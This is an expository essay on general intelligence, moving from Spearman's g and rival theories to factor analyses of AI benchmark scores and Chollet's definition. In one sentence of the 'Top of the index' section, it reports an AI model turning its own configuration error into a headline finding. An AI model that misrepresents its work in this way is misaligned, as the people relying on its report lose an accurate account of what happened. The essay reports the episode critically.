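All fifteen correlations are positive. This is an early example of the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests tend to correlate positively across people. The correlations also shrink, almost without exception, from left to right and from top to bottom. Oddly, musical talent correlated more strongly with Classics than with pitch discrimination.

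Spearman saw that a single common influence would produce such a table. Suppose each subject correlates to some degree with an unseen general factor, and no two subjects have anything else in common. The correlation between two subjects is then the product of their correlations with the factor, which psychologists call loadings. With loadings of 0.96 for Classics, 0.87 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.68 for pitch and 0.65 for music, the products match all fifteen correlations to within 0.06. For English and music, for example, 0.80 × 0.65 is 0.52, and the observed correlation is 0.51. Spearman's own estimates are mostly higher, because he corrected for measurement error. Factor analysis, the family of methods that grew out of his work, looks for ways to summarize many correlations with fewer numbers, as these six loadings summarize fifteen.

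Charles Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The bracketed words allow for more than one capacity, though elsewhere he wrote of "the one great common Intellective Function". In 1904 he declined to discuss what this function was. Later he sometimes equated the general factor, or g, with "mental energy", according to *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*.

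The experiment included only 33 boys from the school, and the pitch figures come from the 22 who took music lessons. But *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that researchers have since found the positive manifold many times, in different cultures and populations. They have also found that some abilities cluster together. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more closely with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, the ability to picture an object turned round. Most models therefore put several broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, between g and the individual tests. Some researchers now also use the best known of these models, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, as a basis for scoring AI.

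### Thomson's hundred processes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed from 1916 onwards that a table like Spearman's could arise without any general factor. Suppose the mind contains 100 independent processes, meaning that strength in one doesn't make a person more likely to be strong in another. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 50. On average, half of the processes in one test, or 25, will also be in another. If each process contributes one unit of variance (the usual measure of how much people differ), each test has a variance of 50 and the two tests share 25. Their correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance of one test, which is 25/50, or 0.5.

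Any given process has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being used in all ten such tests, so most likely no process is common to them all. A factor analysis would still find a strong general factor, with a loading of about 0.71 on each test. This factor would account for about half of the differences between people (0.71 squared is about 0.5). In real sets of tests, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

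Thomson's model can also produce the orderly decline in Spearman's table. A test that uses 81 processes and one that uses 49 will share about 40, giving a correlation of 0.63. This equals 0.9 × 0.7, the correlation expected if the tests had loadings of 0.9 and 0.7, respectively, on a general factor. On this account, Classics ranked highest because it used more processes than the other subjects.

According to *A Gaggle of g's*, Thomson, in his dispute with Spearman, called Spearman's factor, g, "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two later defenders of g, objected that some very narrow tests load highly on it, though one would expect them to draw on few processes. They also pointed out that repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks must overlap a great deal. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) report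 these objections in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* but are unsure how robust the underlying findings are.

### Abilities that help each other, and abilities that share a bottleneck

Two modern theories also explain the positive manifold without a general capacity. Han van der Maas took the first, called mutualism, from mathematical models of ecosystems in which species benefit one another. He proposed that abilities do the same as a child develops. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for instance, and following arguments teaches new words. For each ability i, the model is:

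dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help from the others, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term makes growth start slowly, speed up and then level off. The second adds the help from other abilities. When growth stops, the equation reduces to xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from the rest.

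If vocabulary and reasoning are the only two abilities and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2, a child whose limits are both 100 ends up at 125 in both. A child with the same vocabulary limit but a reasoning limit of 60 ends up at about 117 in vocabulary and 83 in reasoning, so her lower reasoning limit reduces her vocabulary by about eight points. Across many children whose two limits are unrelated and equally variable, the final levels correlate at about 0.38.

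Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model in which all abilities help each other equally predicts exactly the same correlations as a model with one general factor (g) and equal loadings. Scores from a single day of testing therefore can't distinguish between those two models, but scores that follow people over time might. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary, which mutualism predicted and g theory did not. This is good evidence that such effects exist, though it covers only two abilities, and at an age when much of mental development is over. Gilles Gignac has objected that g seems to be stable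 from the age of three, when abilities should have had little time to help each other. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong.

The second account, process overlap theory, is closer to Thomson's. Kovacs and Conway (2019) start from executive processes, which keep attention on a task and hold a goal in mind despite distractions. Remembering a list of words takes little executive processing, but reading a series of sentences while remembering the last word of each takes a lot. Tests of the second kind predict intelligence scores better. Kovacs and Conway propose that nearly all mental tests require some executive processes, along with verbal, spatial or other skills specific to the test.

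In Thomson's model, a strong process can make up for a weak one because the score is a sum, but in process overlap theory a weak executive process acts as a bottleneck. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that good specific skills can compensate for weaker ones in the same domain, but nothing compensates for a weak executive process. For example, someone who loses track of half the questions in any test can't get more than half marks on a vocabulary or spatial test, however good her skills in those areas. Someone who never loses track will do well or badly depending on her specific skills.

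So correlations between tests should be higher among people with low scores than among people with high ones. Kovacs and Conway cite evidence that they are, and treat it as support for the theory. The pattern is less secure than they suggest, since *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* found little evidence of it in children. Kovacs and Conway admit that they have so far defined executive processes only in broad terms, but they insist that there are several and that no single one has to be involved in every test.

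Van der Maas and colleagues think it possible that a general factor, overlapping processes and mutual help all play a part.

### How good is the evidence for g?

As a measurement, g is one of psychology's successes. *Scant evidence* describes it as more reliable than a doctor's measurements of height and weight, and a far better predictor than rival psychological measures. It predicts success in education and at work, and it depends little on which puzzles the testers choose. Kovacs and Conway, who reject the idea of a general capacity, cite a 2004 comparison by Wendy Johnson and colleagues in which sufficiently varied sets of tests yielded the same general factor.

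Differences in g are also partly heritable, meaning that some of the variation between people goes with variation in their genes, and the heritable share rises with age. A total made up of heritable parts will be heritable too, so heritability doesn't show that g is something real in the brain, though defenders of g often take it as a sign that it must be. For example, if genes affect how fast people can sprint and how far they can throw, they will affect decathlon scores, even though no single part of the body produces those scores. Mutualism can also account for the rise in heritability with age.

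Successful prediction also doesn't show that a factor causes the measurements behind it. Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish factors that cause the measurements from factors that only summarise them. If we take readings from several thermometers in each of many places, one factor will explain most of the variation, and that factor is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index summarises many measurements but causes none of them. Kovacs and Conway say that g is an index of this second kind, like socioeconomic status, which summarises people's incomes and degrees without causing them and can still be used to predict other things.

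The main weakness of the thermometer interpretation is that a century of research has produced no agreement on what g is. Candidates have included brain speed, brain size and working memory. This lack of agreement is a reason to doubt the interpretation but hardly refutes it, because biologists worked productively with genes for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. However, if several of these candidates each contributed a little, the result would look much more like Thomson's model than Spearman's.

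### Gould's charge

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Correlations need not have an interesting common cause, and Gould gave the example of his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle, which had all risen together over the years.

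He also argued that an equally good analysis can make g disappear. Tests can be drawn as arrows, with a smaller angle between two arrows the more closely the tests correlate. Suppose the verbal tests point one way and the spatial tests point another, 60 degrees apart, for a correlation of 0.5. An analyst can draw one axis midway between the two groups and call it g, then add a second axis for the contrast between verbal and spatial. Or the analyst can turn both axes so that each lies near one group. The turned axes describe the arrows just as accurately, but they represent a verbal ability and a spatial ability, with no g.

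Defenders of g have a strong reply to this second argument, which is that no choice of axes removes the positive manifold. Two axes at right angles can't both run through the middle of bunches that are 60 degrees apart. If each axis is moved to the middle of its bunch, the axes are also 60 degrees apart, so verbal and spatial ability correlate at 0.5. That correlation needs explaining, and the general factor returns at a higher level, as a factor of factors.

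The charge of reification is harder to dismiss, because factor analysis alone can't show that g is a cause. Jensen could reply that he described g as "a source of variance in performance", not as an object in the head, but a source is still a cause. Kovacs and Conway note that a general factor follows mathematically whenever all the correlations are positive. Without further evidence, saying that tests correlate because of g is therefore close to saying that they correlate because they correlate, which they call an "illusion of explanation". They don't infer that intelligence tests are worthless, and Gould's argument gives no reason to infer it, because an index can be useful even if it doesn't correspond to a real entity.

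### The case for separate capacities

Howard Gardner went further than Gould and proposed a different list of parts. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he argued that people have several intelligences, including linguistic, spatial and interpersonal ones, and that evolution prepared us for particular kinds of mental operation and not for thinking in general. The positive manifold is an awkward fact for him. If the intelligences were fully independent, being good at one would give no hint about the others, and on standard tests it does. Gardner can answer that standard tests cover few of his intelligences. Even so, music was on Spearman's list, and it correlated with everything else. (Spearman also remarked that the best musician in the school was far from the top in his studies, which is quite possible with correlations of 0.5 or 0.6.)

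Brain damage provides more direct evidence for a division of labour. It sometimes causes very specific impairments, which would be surprising if all thinking relied on one mechanism. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can still do sums, play chess and work out what caused what. Jensen and Eysenck argued that such impairments also count against Thomson's theory, since damage to widely shared processes should weaken many abilities at once.

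Few researchers now think that the mind is made up of fully separate parts, each with its own job. *How Smart is Smart?* (2025) calls the mind "semi-modular" because language and spatial reasoning rely on different brain regions, while the same networks often have several roles. This fits process overlap theory fairly well.

Abilities can even work against each other. Gopnik told Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, and that the same changes make them poor at long-term planning. If she is right, no state of a developing mind is best for everything. This trade-off can exist within every child even if, among children of the same age, the better learners also tend to be the better planners.

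### Is general intelligence like phlogiston?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off, and to the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. In an October 2025 post on Bluesky, she called general intelligence an outmoded concept "that does not refer to anything real" and said that a richer scientific frame can better explain whatever it once explained. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she urges scientists to help drive the concept out of research and policy, and to ask which "cluster of intelligent capabilities" people and the planet need.

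The comparison between g and phlogiston works best against the view that g is a hidden cause. Phlogiston was supposed to explain burning, and g is supposed to explain why test scores correlate. But chemists gave up phlogiston because oxygen explained the same observations and also others, such as why metals gain weight when they burn. No rival to g has yet shown such a clear advantage. Chemists also still accepted that things burn after they gave up phlogiston. Similarly, if mutualism or process overlap theory replaced g as the explanation for the correlations, people would still be able to learn an enormous range of tasks, and "general intelligence" in the sense of that range would still refer to something.

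4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a blog post replying to Vallor, grants that general intelligence makes no sense as a scientific goal but defends AGI as a product. Processing words is not a single capacity either, since it includes typing, which machines helped with long before computers, and writing, which people are still paid to do. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and the invention transformed secretarial work without covering all of it. AGI could likewise be a machine that covers enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

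This is a fair defence of definitions based on work. It depends on the claim that many intellectual tasks "come bundled together", so that one product can take over most of a job. It does not support the view that general intelligence is a quantity machines will keep gaining, as 4gravitons accepts.

### Many dimensions and no single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that general intelligence exists but deny that it is one quantity. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so they think it comes in degrees. But they see no correct way to sort goals and environments into types and decide how much each type should count.

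Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 for language and 3 for vision, and system B scores 5 and 6. If both abilities count equally, A has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If vision counts double, B has the higher average, about 5.7 to 5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that any formula for an exact level of intelligence has a roughly equally plausible alternative that gives a very different result. Human vision illustrates the difficulty because it takes extremely complex processing, but most definitions of AGI give it much less weight than verbal puzzles.

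Some comparisons hold whatever the weights. If one system beats another at everything, it scores higher on any formula that rewards success. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure. So their argument rules out ranking all minds from least to most intelligent, but it still allows many comparisons between particular minds.

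A single score loses little information when the dimensions correlate strongly, which is why IQ is a usable summary for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on Gardner for the view that intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, but the positive manifold contradicts this for the skills that tests cover. Their argument is stronger for comparisons between species or between people and machines, because a correlation between puzzle-solving and other abilities in one species does not guarantee the same correlation in anything built differently. Finding out whether AI systems have a general factor of their own requires testing AI systems.

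Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program that identified the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. Critics have concluded from such cases that the program never grasped the concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer with a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that these programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Humans also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence.

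On their view, neither a single mistake that no person would make nor an excellent IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence. Treating either as sufficient assumes that ability at one task reveals ability at the rest, as it partly does in humans. But if a system fails at many unrelated tasks, its range is narrower, whatever the reason. A single failure can also matter a great deal if it exposes how the system was succeeding. For example, a pupil who gets every sum right until the teacher changes the numbers has probably memorised the answers, so the earlier marks are weaker evidence that the pupil can add.

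### Differences between people and the parts of a mind

Factor analysis of test scores compares people with one another, so it can only detect what varies between them. Van der Maas and colleagues warn that a single general factor in people's scores "does not imply that there is one general intelligence module in the brain". Similarly, they argue, knowing that some people play chess better because they have trained more tells us almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move. *Binet’s Error* also argues that children's abilities grow through different mechanisms from those that make one child score higher than another.

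Suppose the taxi owners in a city differ in how much they spend on maintenance. Taxis with good brakes will also tend to have bright headlights and smooth engines, and a factor analysis will yield a strong general factor. But no part of a taxi corresponds to that factor, and a taxi's headlights can fail while its brakes still work, much as a person with aphasia can lose language but still do arithmetic.

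The absence of a general factor also wouldn't show that there is no general capacity. If a thousand identical laptops each had a random selection of programs installed, a laptop that was good at chess would be no more likely than the others to be good at accounts or at editing photographs, so there would be no general factor. Yet in each laptop a single processor would run every program. Human test scores would likewise fail to reveal a general capacity that was equally strong in everyone.

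So even if Spearman was right about why people's scores differ, a machine could have human breadth without any single component corresponding to g. Engineers might also get that breadth from one learning mechanism, even if Gardner or Gopnik is right about how human minds work.

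## Do the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together?

People's scores on different mental tests correlate, but the same need not hold for machines. A chess program and a spam filter have no abilities in common. Researchers test whether today's AI models have a general factor of their own by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. The tests are benchmarks, standard collections of questions or tasks in subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and programming. If "general intelligence" were a label for unrelated abilities, a model's score on one benchmark would not help predict its score on another.

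### One factor or several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks, from school arithmetic to answering questions about a film script. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56, but three factors explained them better than one. Burnell and colleagues interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text). The factors were themselves correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. With so few models, the true correlation between reasoning and language modelling could easily be zero. The sample was also less varied than it looks, since 17 of the 29 models were versions of products from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

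Later studies found a single dominant factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported one from a far larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises their results and adds an analysis of 19 models that each had scores on the same five well-known benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance explained |
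|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis | 82%, by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | About 66%, by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component analysis | 90%, by one component |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because they depend on the method and on which models and tests the researchers included. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a lower figure for newer tests, with one component capturing about half of the variance in benchmarks created since 2023. Every benchmark contributed positively to that component, including tests of graduate-level science, video games and computer-aided design. Only one other component was larger than random data would produce, and the difference was small.

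Benchmarks in different subjects also rank models almost as similarly as benchmarks in the same subject do. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation between their rankings of 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories. The abilities that benchmarks measure are therefore not independent.

### A single scale for models

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so models from different years rarely take the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one numerical scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index works in this way. It assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s, and relates them by a logistic curve:

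expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together so that the curves fit the known scores as closely as possible. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, using other models that share tests with each of them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150, and it likens the index to an IQ test.

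The formula assumes that one number per model is enough, so the existence of an index is not evidence of a general factor. But Epoch finds that the formula predicts individual scores well, which it would not do if abilities were unrelated. The choice of benchmarks also seems to matter little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95, across 118 model versions, between Epoch's index and another built from different benchmarks. Different sets of human tests likewise produce nearly the same g.

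### A common factor without a common ability

Two skills can correlate strongly across AI models even if they are unrelated. Suppose that among models from the same year, scores on each skill have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and scores on one skill don't predict scores on the other. Now suppose that the average score on both rises from 20 in an early year to 80 in a later one because developers worked on both. If we pool equal numbers of models from the two years, the difference between the years contributes 900 to the variance of each skill, and differences within a year contribute only 100. The correlation is 900/1,000, or 0.9. Five such skills would yield a general factor that explained 92% of the variance, slightly more than Krakauer found, even though there would be no general factor within either year.

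The same problem would arise if a psychologist tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together. Shoe size would predict vocabulary, because both increase with age. Human studies avoid this by comparing people of the same age. Among Krakauer's 19 models, scores on the general factor rise steadily with release date, so release date must account for some of the 90%.

To reduce the effect of date, Krakauer also analysed four periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 79% of the variance among three models from before March 2023, 92% among eight from the following year, 80% among seven from the middle of 2024, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that the general factor began to break up when companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are especially good at mathematics. The last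 figure is very weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be right, because with four models and four benchmarks the first component would typically explain more than half of the variance even if the scores were random. The 92% is stronger evidence, and it suggests that abilities rose and fell together even among models of similar age.

Those models still differed in size, or the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the network. Burnell and colleagues found that larger models did better on all three of their factors. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto condensed benchmark scores into a few dimensions and used these to predict more complex abilities. Their method incorporated scale through the hypothesis that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn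 computing power into capability.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in both kinds of study is largely a proxy for language model size. Kearns fitted a different statistical model to public leaderboard results, in which size contributes to several capabilities, and those capabilities and measurement error produce the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an approach like Ruan's did.

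Whether this explains away the general factor depends on why size helps. A bigger library is more useful to both lawyers and gardeners, but only because it has more books on each subject. If a bigger model similarly stores more of every separate skill, size improves all of them without there being a general ability. But a bigger model may instead learn patterns that are useful in many subjects, in which case size would be a rough measure of general ability. Statistically correcting for size removes the correlation in either case, so we can't use it to determine which explanation is true.

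Companies also train their models on much the same internet text and tune them to the same well-known benchmarks. Krakauer points out that psychological testing has no such feedback loop. If every company has one team to raise mathematics scores and another to raise coding scores, the richest companies will tend to do well on both.

### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac were reluctant to call their factor "intelligence". Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills already acquired. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found the models' performance fitted the crystallised kind and saw little evidence of the fluid kind. They proposed the term "artificial general achievement".

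A pupil with excellent marks in ten subjects has learned a wide range of material. Her marks are also evidence of intelligence if she learned it in half the usual time, but much weaker evidence if she had ten private tutors for ten years. Language models are more like the tutored pupil, because they are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They could therefore score well on many benchmarks because their training covered so much, without being unusually good at handling anything new.

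The distinction between achievement and intelligence matters more for some definitions of AGI than for others. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work a system can do, and an employer may not care which of the two the system relies on. Chollet's definition depends on how efficiently a system learns, and benchmark totals are weak evidence of that. Ilić and Gignac's finding is also dated, because the models they studied came before reasoning models. But the distinction still applies to newer systems, and a correlation between benchmark scores can't show whether those systems rely on achievement or intelligence.

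### Does improvement in one area spread to others?

Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so a better test is to train a model further in one area and see whether it improves in others, an effect called transfer.

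The early history of language models fits the idea that AI abilities rise together. Developers trained these models only to predict the next word of text from the internet. As Kearns recounts, work from 2019 indicated that larger models trained this way got better at a range of language tasks, and they later outperformed programs that specialists had built for particular tasks. But the internet contains translations, summaries and answered questions, so the models had seen many examples of these tasks. They may have transferred what they learned from one task to another, or they may have learned each task from its own examples.

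AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, fits the contingent world, since its skill at Go was no use for anything else. Epoch AI finds a fainter sign of that world in the second component of its benchmark data, which separates models good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models are at one end, which is why the component is called "Claudiness", and several OpenAI models are at the other. Anthropic had concentrated on software agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

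Epoch considers this only weak evidence and thinks developers' spending is a better clue. Companies invest heavily in specialised training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improvement in one area spread freely to others. But training on this material could still improve a system's other abilities a good deal.

Training can also improve one ability at the expense of another. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). The models differed in other ways too, so the training may not have caused either difference. Worse language modelling may not matter much, because people seldom need an assistant to continue arbitrary web text.

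Differences between subjects remain in the models of late 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the index separately for the two subjects:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra's two subject scores are six points apart, while GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall. On these benchmarks, the differences between subjects are small compared with models' overall improvement.

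### Top of the index, below standard at work

Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, but most jobs include many that aren't. To see what the scores miss, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The index had also put the two models close together, so it was a good guide to how they compared on this work.

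In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that topped the index. The index compares models with one another, so a lead on it doesn't show how close a model is to doing any particular job acceptably.

All of Epoch's tasks came from one small organisation, and tasks from a different employer could give a different result. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but rates it bad at software engineering. So a model can lead a test of realistic work overall and still be weak in one of the fields.

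The mistakes in the October round suggest why benchmark scores don't carry over reliably to this kind of work. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a person, the first mistake would be technical and the second would be one of judgement, which few benchmarks test. Factor analysis can't make up for this omission, because it only summarises the abilities that researchers chose to measure.

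An average can also hide unevenness within a single task. Hong and colleagues warn that a model scoring 65% isn't necessarily 65% of the way to automating a job, since it may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. They found, for instance, that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes similar unevenness in Fable 5.2, which he considers almost AGI. He says its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors, but it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

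A single score is most useful for comparing models that are far apart. A model 20 points ahead of another will probably beat it on almost any ordinary benchmark, including ones neither has been tested on. The score is much less useful for choosing between close rivals, because most of the correlation between abilities comes from the large differences between weak and strong models. In the example of the two unrelated skills, the correlation was 0.9 when the years were pooled and zero within each year. Small gaps on the index are also uncertain. Epoch re-estimates all the scores as new results come in, and has scored Fable 5.1 at both 164 and 166, a difference as large as the lead Lee reports for GPT-6 Astra.

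## What does François Chollet reject, and what does he keep?

François Chollet rejects the idea of an intelligence that can solve any problem, but he keeps the idea of a machine that learns as widely and efficiently as people do. Critics of AGI often quote his 2017 statement that general intelligence does not exist. Two years later, however, he published a definition of general intelligence, and he has since helped to build three tests of it.

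### The 2017 essay

Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argued against the prediction that an AI able to redesign itself would soon far surpass people. His summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, begins "Intelligence is situational — there is no such thing as general intelligence." On this view, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Chollet thought that our environment currently limits us more than our brains do, and that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilisation.

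He also argued, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has on its own designed an intelligence greater than itself. That is true, but no single brain has designed an airliner from scratch either. Airliners exist because thousands of people built on one another's work. If human intelligence does lie mostly in civilisation, the failure of lone brains to design a greater intelligence is weak evidence about what civilisation can design.

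"Situational" is also ambiguous. A mind could need the right surroundings, as a pianist needs a piano, and still be able to learn almost anything. To deny that general intelligence exists, Chollet needed the stronger claim that minds can cope only with the kinds of problem they developed for. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he explains that he objected first of all to the definition of intelligence behind the prediction. He offered his own definition in 2019.

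### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a task does not show intelligence. We rightly take a strong human chess player to be intelligent, because people have to learn chess, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. We can't make the same inference about Deep Blue, because its engineers supplied its knowledge of the game.

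Chollet says developers can "buy" skill by building knowledge into a system. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program will pass the test, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's.

Developers can also give a system skill at a task by supplying enough data. For example, a table could store millions of situations from a video game with the right move for each, and answer a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. Given unlimited practice games, such a table could master any video game, but it would be no better at anything else. Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this. OpenAI's program Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game Dota 2 and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players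 below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

A fair test therefore needs tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. "Local" generalisation is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task, such as new photographs of cats. "Broad" generalisation is the ability to handle unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks, such as those a household robot would meet in an unfamiliar kitchen. "Extreme" generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he knew of no examples outside biology.

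### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. In a slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

I = average over every task in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The scope is the set of tasks under consideration. For each task, θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system to the required level, so a system that reaches that level half the time loses half its score.

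The other three terms are shares of the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. P, for priors, is the share of those bits that the system already contains when training starts. E, for experience, is the share that training supplies, counting only information that is relevant and still new to the system. If a slow learner needs the same lesson again, the lesson counts again. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing if we combine the untrained system with the simplest program that gets every training example right.

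An example from Chollet shows why that last share may not be zero. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 marked "false" and 0.15 marked "true". The simplest rule is that numbers above zero are true, but this rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Chollet concludes that a program needs extra bits to be ready for surprises. Legg and Hutter's measure gives the most weight to simple environments, whereas Chollet's gives the most credit for tasks on which the simplest rule that fits past data turns out to be wrong.

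Suppose two systems, A and B, reach the same skill on a 1,000-bit task. Each starts with 200 of the bits, and the lessons contain 300 more. A learns the lessons the first time, while B learns nothing until it has seen them six times, so B needs 1,800 bits of experience. The remaining 500 bits are the generalisation difficulty for both. A third system, C, has the entire solution built in.

| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalisation difficulty (GD) | GD / (P + E) |
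|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank all three equal. By Chollet's formula, A is four times as intelligent as B on this task, and C has no intelligence.

When we apply the formula to a language model, we can treat its training text as experience, or we can count experience only from the end of training and treat the text as priors. The formula adds priors and experience together, so either way the text counts against the model to the extent that it was relevant to the task. For the same reason, whatever evolution built into the human brain counts against people.

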